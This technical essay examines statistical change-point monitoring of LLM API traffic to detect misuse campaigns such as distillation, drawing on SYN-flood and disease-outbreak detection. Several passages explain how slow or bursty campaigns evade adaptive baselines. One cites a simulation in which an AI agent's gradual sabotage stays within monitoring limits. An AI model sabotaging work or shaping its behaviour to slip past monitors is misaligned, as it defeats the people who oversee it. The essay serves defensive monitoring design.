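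Counting tokens instead of requests doesn't solve this, because the length of requests also changes. On Chutes, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred over the year. Xiang and colleagues found that average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 with the time of day. For one model, prompts were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight while answers were 18% shorter, so a provider would need separate baselines for input and output tokens.

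### Counts that vary more than Poisson

Burstiness breaks the Poisson assumption that the variance of a count equals its mean. Variance above the mean is called overdispersion. If the gaps between requests are independent, the variance of a count over a long period is about CV² times its mean, where CV is that of the gaps. A CV of 1.5 then makes the standard deviation about 1.5 times what the Poisson model predicts.

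In the example, the true standard deviation would then be 21 requests instead of 14. The provider's allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 5 are in units of 14 requests, so they equal 0.33 and 3.33 true standard deviations. With those values, Siegmund's formula gives an ARL of 72 hours. The ARL falls to 27 hours at a CV of 2 and to 16 hours at a CV of 2.5, the figure Katageri and colleagues cite.

The traces measure burstiness over seconds or minutes, which probably understates the variation between hours. An hourly count mostly averages out a two-minute burst, but not a busy morning. Suppose that requests arrive independently within each hour, but the rate varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 8%, or 16 requests. The variance of the hourly count is then about 450, with 200 from Poisson scatter and about 250 from the changing rate. This is 2.25 times the Poisson variance, so the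 standard deviation is again 1.5 times as large. If the rate varied by 12% instead, the standard deviation would be about twice the Poisson value.

On a stream of a million requests an hour, the same 8% would be 80,000 requests, compared with Poisson scatter of 1,000. At that scale a provider can't use the Poisson model to set a threshold and has to measure the spread of its own counts.

Zhang and colleagues report variance-to-mean ratios only for single milliseconds. The ratio is 1.13 for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and well below 1 for larger ones. These ratios seem to leave out milliseconds with no requests, because the same table gives averages of at least one request per millisecond, whereas the whole platform received only about 140 requests a second. The low ratios are therefore not good evidence of very regular traffic, and the ratios can't be used to estimate the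 spread of hourly counts.

If the provider knows the true spread, it can restore the ARL, but detection will be slower because the same campaign is harder to detect in noisier traffic. Suppose it redesigns the test for a campaign of 14 requests an hour and keeps the ARL at 938 hours. The average delay rises from 10 hours to about 20 when the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the Poisson figure, and to about 31 hours when it is twice the Poisson figure.

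A single corrected figure isn't enough if burstiness changes during the week, as it did for Alibaba's largest model. Suppose the CV is 1.5 on Monday and Tuesday and 1 on Thursday and Friday. A test designed for Poisson counts would have an ARL of 72 hours in the first period and 938 hours in the second, so most of its false alarms would come early in the week. A threshold high enough for Monday would slow detection on Thursday. The provider could let its estimate of the spread vary with recent traffic, but a campaign that arrived in bursts would then raise the estimate and become harder to detect.

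### Busy hours that come in runs

Nixon and colleagues found autocorrelation, which is dependence between measurements close in time, in the gaps between requests. For many of the bursty models on Chutes, short gaps tended to follow short gaps and long gaps tended to follow long ones. Busy and quiet periods therefore persisted, which violates the assumption of independence.

CUSUM is particularly vulnerable because it adds measurements up. Suppose the hourly counts come in identical pairs, with the second hour repeating the first. The mean and standard deviation of a single hour are unchanged, so a provider checking only those would find nothing wrong. But each pair adds twice the usual score, which has the same effect as halving the threshold to 2.5 and measuring once every two hours. The ARL is then 69 pairs, or 138 hours. With runs of four identical hours, it is about 62 hours.

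Raising the threshold from 5 to about 8.6 restores the ARL to 938 hours when counts come in pairs. The test then takes about 18 hours, instead of about 10, to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

Identical pairs are an extreme simplification. Statisticians more often use a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), in which each deviation is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus independent noise. If φ is 0.5, the variance of a sum over many hours is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 3 times what it would be if the hours were independent.

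Quality engineers have known about the problem for half a century. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, credit Johnson and Bagshaw with a 1974 formula that adjusts CUSUM's ARL for an AR(1) stream. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* derives an approximate formula for a variant of CUSUM.

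*EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) provides tables for designing tests on an AR(1) stream with added random error, and reports that correlation can significantly change the tests' properties. That model is a reasonable first guess for API traffic. The AR(1) part would represent slowly changing demand, and the added error would represent the scatter of individual requests. A provider would still have to estimate both parts from its own data.

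In *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003) found that autocorrelation lengthens the ARL of Shewhart's chart, which looks only at the latest measurement. Extreme measurements come in clumps, so the waits between clumps are longer. To bring the ARL back to 370 when φ is 0.9, an engineer has to tighten the limit from 3 standard deviations to 2.71. A provider running Shewhart's chart alongside CUSUM would therefore need to correct the two thresholds in opposite directions.

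Larsen and colleagues describe two common remedies for autocorrelation. One is to keep monitoring the original data but adjust the limits. The other is to forecast each measurement from earlier ones and monitor the forecast errors, which are independent if the model is right. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) shows that the second remedy turns an AR(1) stream back into the classical problem, as long as the provider knows φ and the change doesn't affect it.

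Forecasting restores the false-alarm guarantee, but it also hides part of the campaign. If a campaign adds a constant number of requests, the first forecast error after it starts contains the whole increase. Later forecasts are based on counts that already include the campaign, so each later error contains only a fraction 1 − φ of the increase. When φ is 0.5, a campaign that raises the counts by one standard deviation shifts the errors by half that amount. This is 0.58 of the errors' own standard deviation, because the errors vary less than the counts. With an ARL of 938 hours, a test redesigned for that shift takes about 25 hours to detect the campaign instead of 10.

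A campaign may also change φ, for example if its software sends requests at an unusually regular pace. Polunchenko and Raghavan found that, for a given ARL, the change is hardest to detect at a particular value of the new correlation. The campaign's operator is unlikely to know that value, but the provider can't assume that every change in correlation will make the campaign easier to detect.

### Learning the baseline from limited data

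Even if traffic were perfectly stable and the model fit it well, the provider would still have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past data. With 100 independent hours of data, about four days, the typical error in the estimated mean is a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.4 requests. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the true ARL is about 415 hours. If it is too high by that amount, the ARL is about 2,260 hours, but detection is slower. Errors of this size are common in both directions, and the provider can't tell which one it has made.

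After 100 hours, the estimate of the spread is typically off by about 7%, and an estimate that is 7% too low reduces the ARL to about 500 hours, even if the estimated mean is exactly right. Autocorrelation makes the errors larger. With φ at 0.5, 100 hours are only as informative about the mean as 33 independent hours.

A longer history makes the baseline more accurate if traffic is stable, but can make it worse if traffic is growing. With 720 independent hours, or 30 days, of stable traffic, the typical error in the mean falls to 0.04 standard deviations and the ARL stays between about 690 and 1,290 hours. If ordinary traffic grows by 1% a month, however, an average over the past month lags by about half a month's growth, or one request an hour, which is 0.07 standard deviations. An average over six months has very little random error but lags by about six requests an hour, or 0.43 standard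 deviations, which is nearly enough to bring the ARL down to 38 hours.

In *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009) designed a CUSUM that doesn't require normal or independent measurements but still needs training data. It uses these data to estimate the ordinary variance and the sum of the covariances at all time lags, which captures autocorrelation. The sum is harder to estimate because it depends on how measurements far apart in time are related. The method also assumes that the training data come from a stable process.

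Past traffic may also contain misuse. Nixon and colleagues found that many users of one popular model on Chutes became active within the same short period. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications could explain this, for instance if someone used several accounts to get around the platform's limits. They don't establish whether it was misuse, and there are innocent explanations. But if a provider estimated its baseline from data that included a real campaign, CUSUM would miss that campaign for as long as it continued at the same rate, and would be slower to detect a new one after the old one ended.

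### Real changes that are not misuse

Some of the sharpest changes in the traces are real changes in traffic, not noise or estimation error, and CUSUM correctly detects them. For a provider looking for misuse, these detections can still be false alarms, because traffic can change without a coordinated campaign.

Zhang and colleagues note that a new model release can quickly redirect traffic and cause a surge. On Chutes, two DeepSeek models dominated in the early months, but their share declined as newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became popular. A test on any one of these models would have flagged its rise or fall even without misuse.

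A single customer can have the same effect. In the traffic to one of Alibaba's smaller models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, an average of about 3% each. If a client of that size doubled its use, a stream of 200 requests an hour would rise by about six, almost half a standard deviation. Xiang and colleagues traced a sudden jump in traffic to an image model to one client, whose requests all contained images of the same size. The jump could easily look like an automated campaign from the outside, but it might just as well have come from a new product.

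Outages can also raise the count. Wang and colleagues report that, on average, more than 5% of requests to ChatGPT through the chat service failed. If a fault causes 5% of requests to fail and customers' software resends each of them once, a stream of 200 requests an hour rises to 210 with no change in demand. A campaign that added ten requests an hour would produce the same count.

Other changes may have no obvious cause. Yu and colleagues describe a five-minute period in which moderate traffic to two models was followed by a burst of traffic to only one of them, and say that such shifts happen "without discernible triggers". A provider that can see which accounts sent the requests is more likely to find the trigger, but it still has to investigate.

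Raising the threshold does little to reduce these alarms. Suppose that a launch, an outage or a large customer causes one lasting, detectable change a week, and that the test's ARL on unchanged traffic is 938 hours. Chance and legitimate changes together cause an alarm about every 142 hours, or six days. If the provider raises the ARL to ten years, the interval increases only to seven days, because nearly all the alarms are then correct detections of legitimate changes. With a threshold high enough to avoid detecting those changes, the test would also miss campaigns of the same size.

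After each lasting change the provider also needs a new baseline. If it only resets the test after a launch that raised traffic by one standard deviation, the alarm will go off again about ten hours later. If it pauses the test for four days to collect 100 hours of new data, a campaign that starts during the pause becomes part of the baseline. Someone running a campaign can time it to start then without knowing the threshold, because new models are announced publicly.

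Separating the largest customers from the rest could remove many of these alarms. Xiang and colleagues found that a few top clients caused most of the unpredictable shifts, while most clients' behaviour remained stable. Suppose the smaller clients send 20 of the 200 requests an hour and a campaign adds ten through small accounts. Under the Poisson model, the increase is 0.7 standard deviations of the whole stream but 2.2 standard deviations of the smaller clients' stream. Separation helps detection only if the campaign uses small accounts, because an operator who buys access through a large reseller would be in the stream that the provider had set aside.

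## Flooding attacks and disease outbreaks: earlier use on changing human activity

Network engineers and epidemiologists ran change-point tests on unstable counts long before language model APIs existed. Connections to a university network and weekly influenza cases both depend on human habits, so they have cycles, bursts and long-term growth, as API requests do. Some engineers changed what they counted to deal with this, while epidemiologists mostly tried to estimate the normal count more accurately.

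### Counting connections that never finish

A computer opens an ordinary internet connection by sending a packet called a SYN. The server replies with a SYN/ACK, sets aside memory for the connection and waits for a final acknowledgement. In a SYN flood, attackers send large numbers of SYNs with false return addresses. The final acknowledgements never arrive, and the half-open connections fill the server's memory until the server can't accept connections from real users.

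A test on the number of SYNs would raise a false alarm every busy morning. Wang, Zhang and Shin, in *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2002), avoided this by using the fact that ordinary connections also end, usually with a packet called a FIN. A busy morning brings more of both packets, whereas a flood brings only SYNs. For each 20-second period they computed

Xₙ = (SYNs − FINs) / F̄

where F̄ is a running average of the number of FINs per period. The subtraction removes changes in demand, which affect both packets equally, and the division puts large and small networks on the same scale. The details took some care. Most connections last 12 to 19 seconds, so the count of FINs starts ten seconds after the count of SYNs. Some connections end abruptly with a reset packet instead, and three-quarters of those packets count as FINs.

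In normal traffic X stays near zero at any hour. The test then adds it up:

yₙ = max(0, yₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − a)

The test raises an alarm when y exceeds a threshold N. The constant a plays the same role as the allowance in the standard CUSUM. The test is non-parametric, so it doesn't assume a normal, Poisson or other specific distribution. But it requires the average of X to be below a before an attack and above a during one, and the dependence between measurements to fade as they get further apart.

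The researchers ran the test on recorded traffic from a computer company and two American universities, and it raised no false alarms. They then added simulated floods to the traffic leaving the University of North Carolina, which averaged 188 FINs a second. With a = 0.2 and N = 0.6, the test detected every flood of 100 SYNs a second within 20 seconds. It took about a minute and a half to detect floods of 50 a second and nearly six minutes to detect floods of 35 a second. It missed 30% of floods of 33 a second. In theory, the weakest detectable flood is 0.2 × 188, or about 38 SYNs a second. The actual limit was slightly lower, probably because normal traffic contains a few more SYNs than FINs.

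The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the recordings were short. The longest in the follow-up paper by Wang, Zhang and Shin, *Change-Point Monitoring for the Detection of DoS Attacks* (2004), covers three hours and eleven minutes of a Thursday afternoon at the University of Auckland. A test with an ARL of 64 minutes would have a 5% chance of running that long without a false alarm. The values of y are more reassuring, since they never rose above 0.32 and the threshold was 1.05, but none of this evidence covers a night or a weekend.

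The researchers chose the threshold to give a detection delay of three periods, not to meet a target ARL. For false alarms, they relied on a theorem that the probability of an alarm in any normal period is about c₁·exp(−c₂N), and they wrote that the two constants "only play a secondary role". That is hard to accept for c₂, which multiplies the threshold N inside the exponent. If c₁ is 1 and c₂N is 10, false alarms come about every 22,000 periods, but if burstier traffic halves c₂, they come about every 148.

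An attacker who knows about the test can defeat it by sending a FIN with every SYN. The test in the 2004 paper therefore compares outgoing SYNs with incoming SYN/ACKs at the attacker's network. The victim's server sends the SYN/ACKs to the false addresses, so the attacker can't easily make the two counts match. Attackers can still spread a flood across many networks. By the paper's figures, a flood strong enough to disable a well-protected server could stay near the detection limit if it came from 628 networks the size of North Carolina's.

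### A false-alarm target tested on real traffic

Tartakovsky, Rozovskii and colleagues (2006) derived a similar exponential formula in *A Novel Approach to Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks*, but said that its constants were difficult to compute without a model of the traffic. They advised engineers to measure the false-alarm rate by experiment.

In *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods*, Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2012) tested changepoint detection on a real SYN flood against a chat server at the University of Michigan. They counted attempted connections every 20 milliseconds. Before the attack, the counts averaged 1,669 with a standard deviation of 114, while a Poisson model would predict a standard deviation of 41. In *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2012)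 also found that the variance of real network traffic was a multiple of its mean, whereas a Poisson model assumes the two are equal.

The Michigan experiment gives three different ARLs for the same CUSUM. The scores came from a normal model and the threshold was 6.68, so if ordinary traffic had been independent and exactly normal, the e^h bound would have guaranteed an ARL of at least 796 samples. The researchers chose the threshold by drawing 100,000 values from the recorded pre-attack traffic and adjusting the threshold until the simulated ARL was about 500. The traffic looked roughly normal on a graph, but it presumably had more extreme values than a normal distribution would. When they ran the test on the traffic itself, it raised about seven false alarms per 1,000 samples, which is about one every 140.

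The simulation matched the spread and shape of the counts, so something else must explain the last drop, from 500 to about 140. The most likely reason is autocorrelation, because values drawn at random from a recording lose their original order and busy moments no longer come in runs.

CUSUM detected the attack after about ten samples, or a fifth of a second, and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule after seven. This speed came with about 21 false alarms a minute. Tartakovsky and colleagues accepted that rate because they envisaged a second, slower program that would examine the traffic's frequency spectrum after each alarm and discard the false ones. A provider could likewise run a simple test on request counts and follow each alarm with an automated check that takes more computation, but human analysts couldn't review 21 alarms a minute.

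### Regression on past seasons

Epidemiologists rarely have a second count to compare against, as SYN-flood detection has with FIN packets. Influenza cases rise every winter, for example, and no other count rises with ordinary influenza but not with an outbreak. Health agencies therefore predict the number of cases for the season and look for an excess.

The simplest methods ignore the season and use only recent data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed three of them, C1, C2 and C3, for its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). As *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* explains, C1 raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days. C2 leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the baseline. C3 adds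 up the excess over three days.

Seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the counts were independent and normal and the agency knew their true mean and standard deviation, a limit of three standard deviations would cause a false alarm every 741 days on average. C1 estimates both from seven days of counts, so it would cause one about every 65 days. An agency that monitored 100 diseases this way would have more than one false alarm a day, even if the counts did not vary by season.

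Researchers disagree about how well a short baseline handles seasonal change. *FluBreaks*, which ran the EARS methods on counts of influenza-related web searches, cites earlier work showing that a shorter baseline protects CUSUM from seasonal change. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested the EARS methods on seven and a half years of Ethiopian data and found that they caught most outbreaks but also raised many false alarms, because they couldn't distinguish an outbreak from the normal seasonal rise. Both can be right, since a short baseline adjusts quickly enough for a gradual seasonal rise but not for a steep one.

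The statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published a more thorough method in 1996 for weekly infection reports in England and Wales. To judge the current week, the Farrington algorithm takes counts from the same week in each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side, 35 in all. It fits a regression to these counts that allows for a long-term trend and overdispersion, then predicts the current week's count and raises an alarm if the actual count is above an upper limit.

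Some of those 35 weeks may themselves contain outbreaks, which would raise the limit and hide the next one. The algorithm therefore fits the regression twice. After the first fit, it divides the weight of each week that was far above the prediction by the square of the number of standard deviations it was above, then fits again.

Suppose that 32 of the weeks average 20 cases with Poisson scatter and the other three, during an old outbreak, had 60 cases each, and ignore the trend. With equal weights, the mean is 23.4 and the standard deviation is 12.2, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is about 60. The outbreak weeks are three standard deviations above the mean, so the second fit gives each of them a ninth of the normal weight. The mean falls to 20.4 and the limit to about 39. A new outbreak of 50 cases would now cause an alarm, which it would not have done under the first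 limit.

Angela Noufaily and colleagues revised the algorithm in 2013, and epidemiologists call the new version Farrington Flexible. The original gave less weight to any week more than one standard deviation above the expected count, which included many ordinary weeks. This made the baseline too low and caused false alarms. The revision gives less weight only to weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above it. It also uses data from the whole year, with a term for the season, and leaves out the most recent 26 weeks.

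### Charts on the residuals

Like Shewhart's chart, the Farrington algorithm tests only the latest week's count, so a small outbreak that lasts a month may never cross the limit. Running CUSUM on the residuals (actual minus predicted counts) combines a seasonal baseline with a test that accumulates evidence from week to week.

In a hypothetical example on API traffic, a regression predicts 240 requests for 10 a.m. on Monday and 160 for 4 a.m. on Sunday, with a variance 2.25 times the mean. The standard deviations are then about 23 and 19. If each hour has 21 more requests than predicted, the residuals are 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations. After subtracting the usual allowance of 0.5, CUSUM adds 0.4 for Monday and 0.6 for Sunday. The same excess adds more to the CUSUM in the quieter hour, and the daily cycle no longer causes alarms by itself.

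Results in public health have been mixed. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (2017) tested a regression-based CUSUM among many other methods on simulated data. The CUSUM detected most outbreaks but produced enough false alarms that they could overwhelm an epidemiologist. It used a formula that makes Poisson counts roughly normal, so overdispersion may partly explain the false alarms. The revised Farrington algorithm had few false alarms but missed most outbreaks. The study concluded that no method was good enough for a large surveillance system, but noted that the results depended on how its software configured each method.

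Farrington Flexible did better in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (2019), which used daily counts. C1, C2 and C3 had considerably lower specificity than the other methods, and Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity and specificity of the rest. Only 0.27% of its alarms were false, compared with 1.0% for C1 and 2.3% for C3. But it smooths the data over several days, and a method designed for daily counts typically found outbreaks two or three days sooner.

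Percentages like these are hard to apply to other settings because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common outbreaks are in the test data. If outbreaks were ten times rarer, that share would be nearly ten times as large with the same method. The false-positive rate, which the review *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* calculates over weeks without an outbreak, is more useful. A rate of 1% means roughly one false alarm every two years for a single disease, and five a week for an agency that monitors 500 diseases.

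### Baselines that follow the traffic

A regression needs years of history. Network engineers often use an exponentially weighted mean instead, which follows recent traffic. Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, ran CUSUM on the difference between each ten-second count of SYNs and such a mean. Each updated mean was 98% of the old mean plus 2% of the new count.

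They added simulated attacks to 11-hour recordings of network traffic. When attacks raised traffic by half, CUSUM detected all of them, after 10.25 intervals on average, and fewer than 9% of its alarms were false. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm after four consecutive high counts, also detected all of them, but 32% of its alarms were false. On traffic from the University of Crete, their method did better than the SYN-FIN test. Modelling the daily cycle explicitly brought little benefit. That makes sense for ten-second counts, because the mean mostly reflected about the last eight minutes of traffic, and the time of day hardly matters over so short a period. With hourly counts, the same mean would reflect about two days and blend day with night, so a provider would have to remove the daily cycle first.

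A baseline that learns from recent traffic also learns from a campaign. Suppose traffic grows by g requests an hour, every hour, and the mean takes a fraction λ from each new count. If eₙ is the gap between the count and the baseline, then apart from random scatter

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − λ)eₙ + g

The gap stops growing when it reaches g/λ, because the baseline then rises as fast as the traffic. It stays that size however large the campaign becomes.

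The table below applies this to the standard CUSUM on a stream of 200 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 14. The fast baseline has λ = 0.02 and a memory of about two days, and the slow one has λ = 0.002 and a memory of about three weeks. All the numbers are assumed or calculated. The alarm times come from Siegmund's formula. They apply once the gap has reached its full size, and they leave out random error in the baseline.

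| Growth of traffic per 30 days | Gap, fast baseline | Average hours to an alarm | Gap, slow baseline | Average hours to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 938 | 0 | 938 |
| 2 requests an hour (ordinary growth of 1%) | 0.14 | 863 | 1.4 | 418 |
| 14.4 requests an hour (slow campaign) | 1 | 520 | 10 | 19 |
| 72 requests an hour (faster campaign) | 5 | 75 | 50 | 2 |

The fast baseline absorbs ordinary growth almost perfectly, but it also absorbs most of the slow campaign. After 150 days that campaign would be sending 72 requests an hour and would have collected about 130,000 answers. The provider would have had about seven alarms in that time, compared with four expected without a campaign, and the difference would be too small to show that one was under way. An operator who started at 72 requests an hour would probably set off the alarm within two hours. The slow baseline exposes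 the slow campaign, but it more than doubles the rate of false alarms from ordinary growth.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. They reduced the whole group's behaviour to a single number and monitored it with a Shewhart chart. When the chart's limits were fixed after an initial period, it raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the last 200 steps prevented most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent start giving sabotaged answers. The chart with recalculated limits clearly detected sabotage that built up over 10 steps. When the sabotage took 800 steps to reach the same level, the number stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower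 level than after the sudden attack.

They also proved that a chart with a moving window of w measurements can detect a sudden, lasting shift only during the first w measurements after it. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the chance of an alarm falls back to the false-alarm rate. The same happens to CUSUM with a moving-window baseline, except that its total retains the evidence that accumulated while the shift was entering the window. Helm and colleagues add that an attacker can prevent this build-up by keeping each step's shift below the allowance. The table suggests that the attacker needs a larger margin. A gap of five requests, though below the allowance of seven, still causes an alarm within about three days because random scatter carries the total over the threshold.

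In their main theorem, an attacker spreads a fixed number of harmful moves over an ever longer time, and the chance of detection approaches the false-alarm rate. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and catch every slow attacker, but they have proved this only for adaptive charts, under assumptions that include a stationary baseline. They acknowledge that their own simulation doesn't have one. A distiller could spread out its queries in this way, but answers that take two years to collect may come from an outdated model.

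Designers can slow the baseline's absorption of an attack. The 2006 algorithm by Tartakovsky and colleagues updates its estimate of normal traffic only when the CUSUM statistic is at zero, so traffic that already looks suspicious doesn't enter the baseline. In one simulation, it took 35 seconds to detect an attack that grew steadily for 60 seconds. A slow enough campaign would still enter the baseline, because the statistic would keep returning to zero. The revised Farrington algorithm is stricter, since it leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of its baseline. A campaign less than half a year old therefore can't affect the baseline, but the baseline also misses the last half-year of legitimate growth, except for what the regression projects from the earlier trend.

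### What a provider could borrow

Ratios carry over well to API traffic. A provider could monitor the share of requests that ask for written-out reasoning, but an operator could keep that share constant by padding with other requests, as SYN flooders could by sending extra FINs. If reasoning requests make up 2% of traffic, the operator would have to send 49 other requests with each one and, unlike the flooder, pay for them. A denominator outside the operator's control would be better still, such as the number of requests from customers who have held accounts for years.

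Seasonal regression is also useful for the daily and weekly cycles in API traffic, because a few months contain many repetitions of both. Giving less weight to unusual weeks would keep a short past campaign from distorting the baseline. This weighting wouldn't help with a campaign that ran through most of the history, since the weeks it affected wouldn't look unusual.

A provider can set the threshold by replaying past traffic through the test and counting the alarms. The Michigan experiment shows why the provider should keep the traffic in its original order, or at least in blocks of a week or more, instead of drawing hours at random. A year without a false alarm shows only, at 95% confidence, that the ARL is at least about four months. Even that is too optimistic if the provider used the same year to choose the threshold, so it should keep some of the data for a final check.

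Health agencies can also test their methods against past outbreaks that laboratories and field investigators have confirmed. A provider knows only about the past campaigns it caught. By replaying past traffic, it can estimate how quickly a new test would have detected those campaigns, but any other alarm could be a false alarm or an undetected campaign. It can also add simulated campaigns to real traffic, as the network researchers did with floods, but the result then depends on how closely the simulations match what real operators do.

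The population that a health agency monitors changes slowly enough that data from the same week five years ago are still informative. Few AI models stay in service that long, so a provider would probably retire a model before collecting five years of data on it. On the hosting platform Chutes, the most popular models changed within a year.

A flooding attack also needs a minimum rate to succeed. According to Wang, Zhang and Shin, disabling even an unprotected server takes about 500 SYNs a second, and a test run near the victim detected a flood of that size within one 20-second period. A distiller, by contrast, needs a certain total number of answers but can collect them at any rate, so no threshold is low enough to catch every campaign that could succeed.

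## E-detectors: a guaranteed run length without a known distribution

CUSUM's guarantee requires knowing the full baseline distribution, which a provider can only estimate. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) shows how to guarantee an ARL with much less knowledge. The provider specifies a class of baselines, for example every stream in which a classifier is expected to flag at most 1.5% of each hour's requests. The test then has at least the promised ARL on every stream in the class. The measurements don't have to be normal, independent or free of daily cycles.

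An e-detector is a statistic M that is never negative and satisfies

E[M_T] ≤ E[T]

for every stopping time T and every baseline in the class. In other words, whatever rule the provider uses to decide when to stop, the average value of M at that moment is no larger than the average number of measurements taken.

The guarantee follows in two lines. Let T be the first time that M reaches 1/a. Then M_T is at least 1/a, so

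1/a ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T]

and E[T] is the ARL. (If there is some chance that M never reaches 1/a, the ARL is infinite and the claim still holds.) A provider that wants an ARL of at least 10,000 hours sets the threshold at 10,000, without simulating its traffic.

### Building an e-detector from bets

To construct an e-detector, the provider needs a nonnegative multiplier L_n, computed from the nth measurement. Given the earlier measurements, its expected value must be at most 1 under every baseline in the class. L_n is then the return on a bet that doesn't make money on average while there is no campaign. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory of evidence on this idea, treating a gambler's large winnings at someone's stated odds as evidence that the odds are wrong. In ordinary CUSUM, L_n is the likelihood ratio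 f₁/f₀, and the bet is exactly fair.

As in the proof of CUSUM's guarantee, the provider stakes one new dollar every hour and reinvests all earlier winnings. The e-Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, or e-SR, is the total holding:

M₀ = 0, and M_n = L_n (M_{n−1} + 1)

The e-CUSUM is the value of the single most successful dollar:

M₀ = 0, and M_n = L_n max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Given the past, L_n averages at most 1, so the e-SR averages at most M_{n−1} + 1 after the next hour. It therefore grows by at most 1 an hour on average, which makes it an e-detector. The e-CUSUM is also an e-detector, because it is the value of the best single dollar, which can't exceed the e-SR's total.

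With the same threshold, the e-SR never raises its alarm later than the e-CUSUM. Suppose L_n is 1 every hour. The e-SR then equals n and reaches 10,000 in hour 10,000, matching the guaranteed run length, while the e-CUSUM stays at 1 forever. A provider could lower the e-CUSUM's threshold, but choosing the right value would require the detailed knowledge of the baseline that e-detectors are meant to make unnecessary. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the e-SR for baselines that change over time.

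They tried the e-SR and e-CUSUM on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The baseline class contained every sequence of games in which the team's expected margin, given its earlier results, was at most −1 point. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and set the threshold for an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or about twelve seasons. The e-SR raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in LeBron James's first season back with the team, and the e-CUSUM on 6 February 2016. The scores are real data, but the researchers chose the ceiling of −1 after seeing a poor first season. One well-known success is also little evidence of typical delays.

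### A ceiling on the share of flagged requests

The same construction works for an API. Let X_n be the share of requests in hour n that a misuse classifier flags, and let m be a ceiling on its expected value at baseline. The multiplier is

L_n = 1 + c(X_n − m)

where c, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1/m so that L_n can't be negative. Given the past, the expected value of L_n is 1 + c(E[X_n | past] − m), which is at most 1 whenever the conditional mean E[X_n | past] is at most m. The variance of X_n, the shape of its distribution and the dependence between hours don't matter otherwise.

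All the numbers in this example are assumed. The ceiling is 0.015, c is 30 and the threshold is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A campaign raises the flagged share to 0.030. Ignoring random scatter, L_n is then 1 + 30 × 0.015 = 1.45 every hour, and the e-CUSUM reaches the threshold after

log(10,000) / log(1.45) = 9.21 / 0.372 ≈ 25 hours

The e-SR raises an alarm after 22 hours if monitoring starts when the campaign does. If monitoring had already been running with the share steady at 0.013, the e-SR would have settled at about 16 by then, instead of starting from zero, and the alarm would come after 17 hours.

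Now suppose there is no campaign, but the ordinary share settles at 0.016, one extra flagged request per thousand. L_n is 1.03, and the e-CUSUM reaches 10,000 after 9.21 / 0.0296, or about 310 hours. The e-SR takes about 190 hours. A provider that expected at most one false alarm every 14 months would get one about every 13 days with the e-CUSUM, or every eight days with the e-SR. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the full distribution, but it depends heavily on the ordinary share staying below the ceiling. A routine classifier update could easily raise the share by one request per thousand.

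The provider can leave more room by raising the ceiling, but this slows detection. The e-CUSUM takes 35 hours to detect the same campaign with m at 0.020 and 66 hours with m at 0.025. A higher ceiling also allows more misuse. If the platform handles 10,000 requests an hour and the classifier ordinarily flags 1.4% of them, a ceiling of 2% allows a campaign to send about 60 flagged requests an hour indefinitely.

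An average below the ceiling does not by itself satisfy the condition on the conditional mean. Suppose the share averages 0.012, which is below the ceiling, but half of each hour's deviation from that average carries over into the next hour's expected value. After an hour at 0.020, the expected share for the next hour is 0.016, which breaks the condition. The theorem allows any form of dependence, but a provider whose busy periods persist has to set the ceiling above the highest hourly forecast.

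A daily cycle doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee if its peak stays below the ceiling m. The ceiling can also vary by hour, as long as the provider fixes each value before seeing that hour's data. Forecast errors then threaten the guarantee only if they make the ceiling too low, though a ceiling that is too high delays detection. The proof doesn't depend on shares being at most 1, so the method also works for request counts. But a single ceiling would work badly for counts. If ordinary traffic swings between 160 and 240 requests an hour, the ceiling has to be at least 240, and a campaign that added ten requests an hour would have almost no effect on the test.

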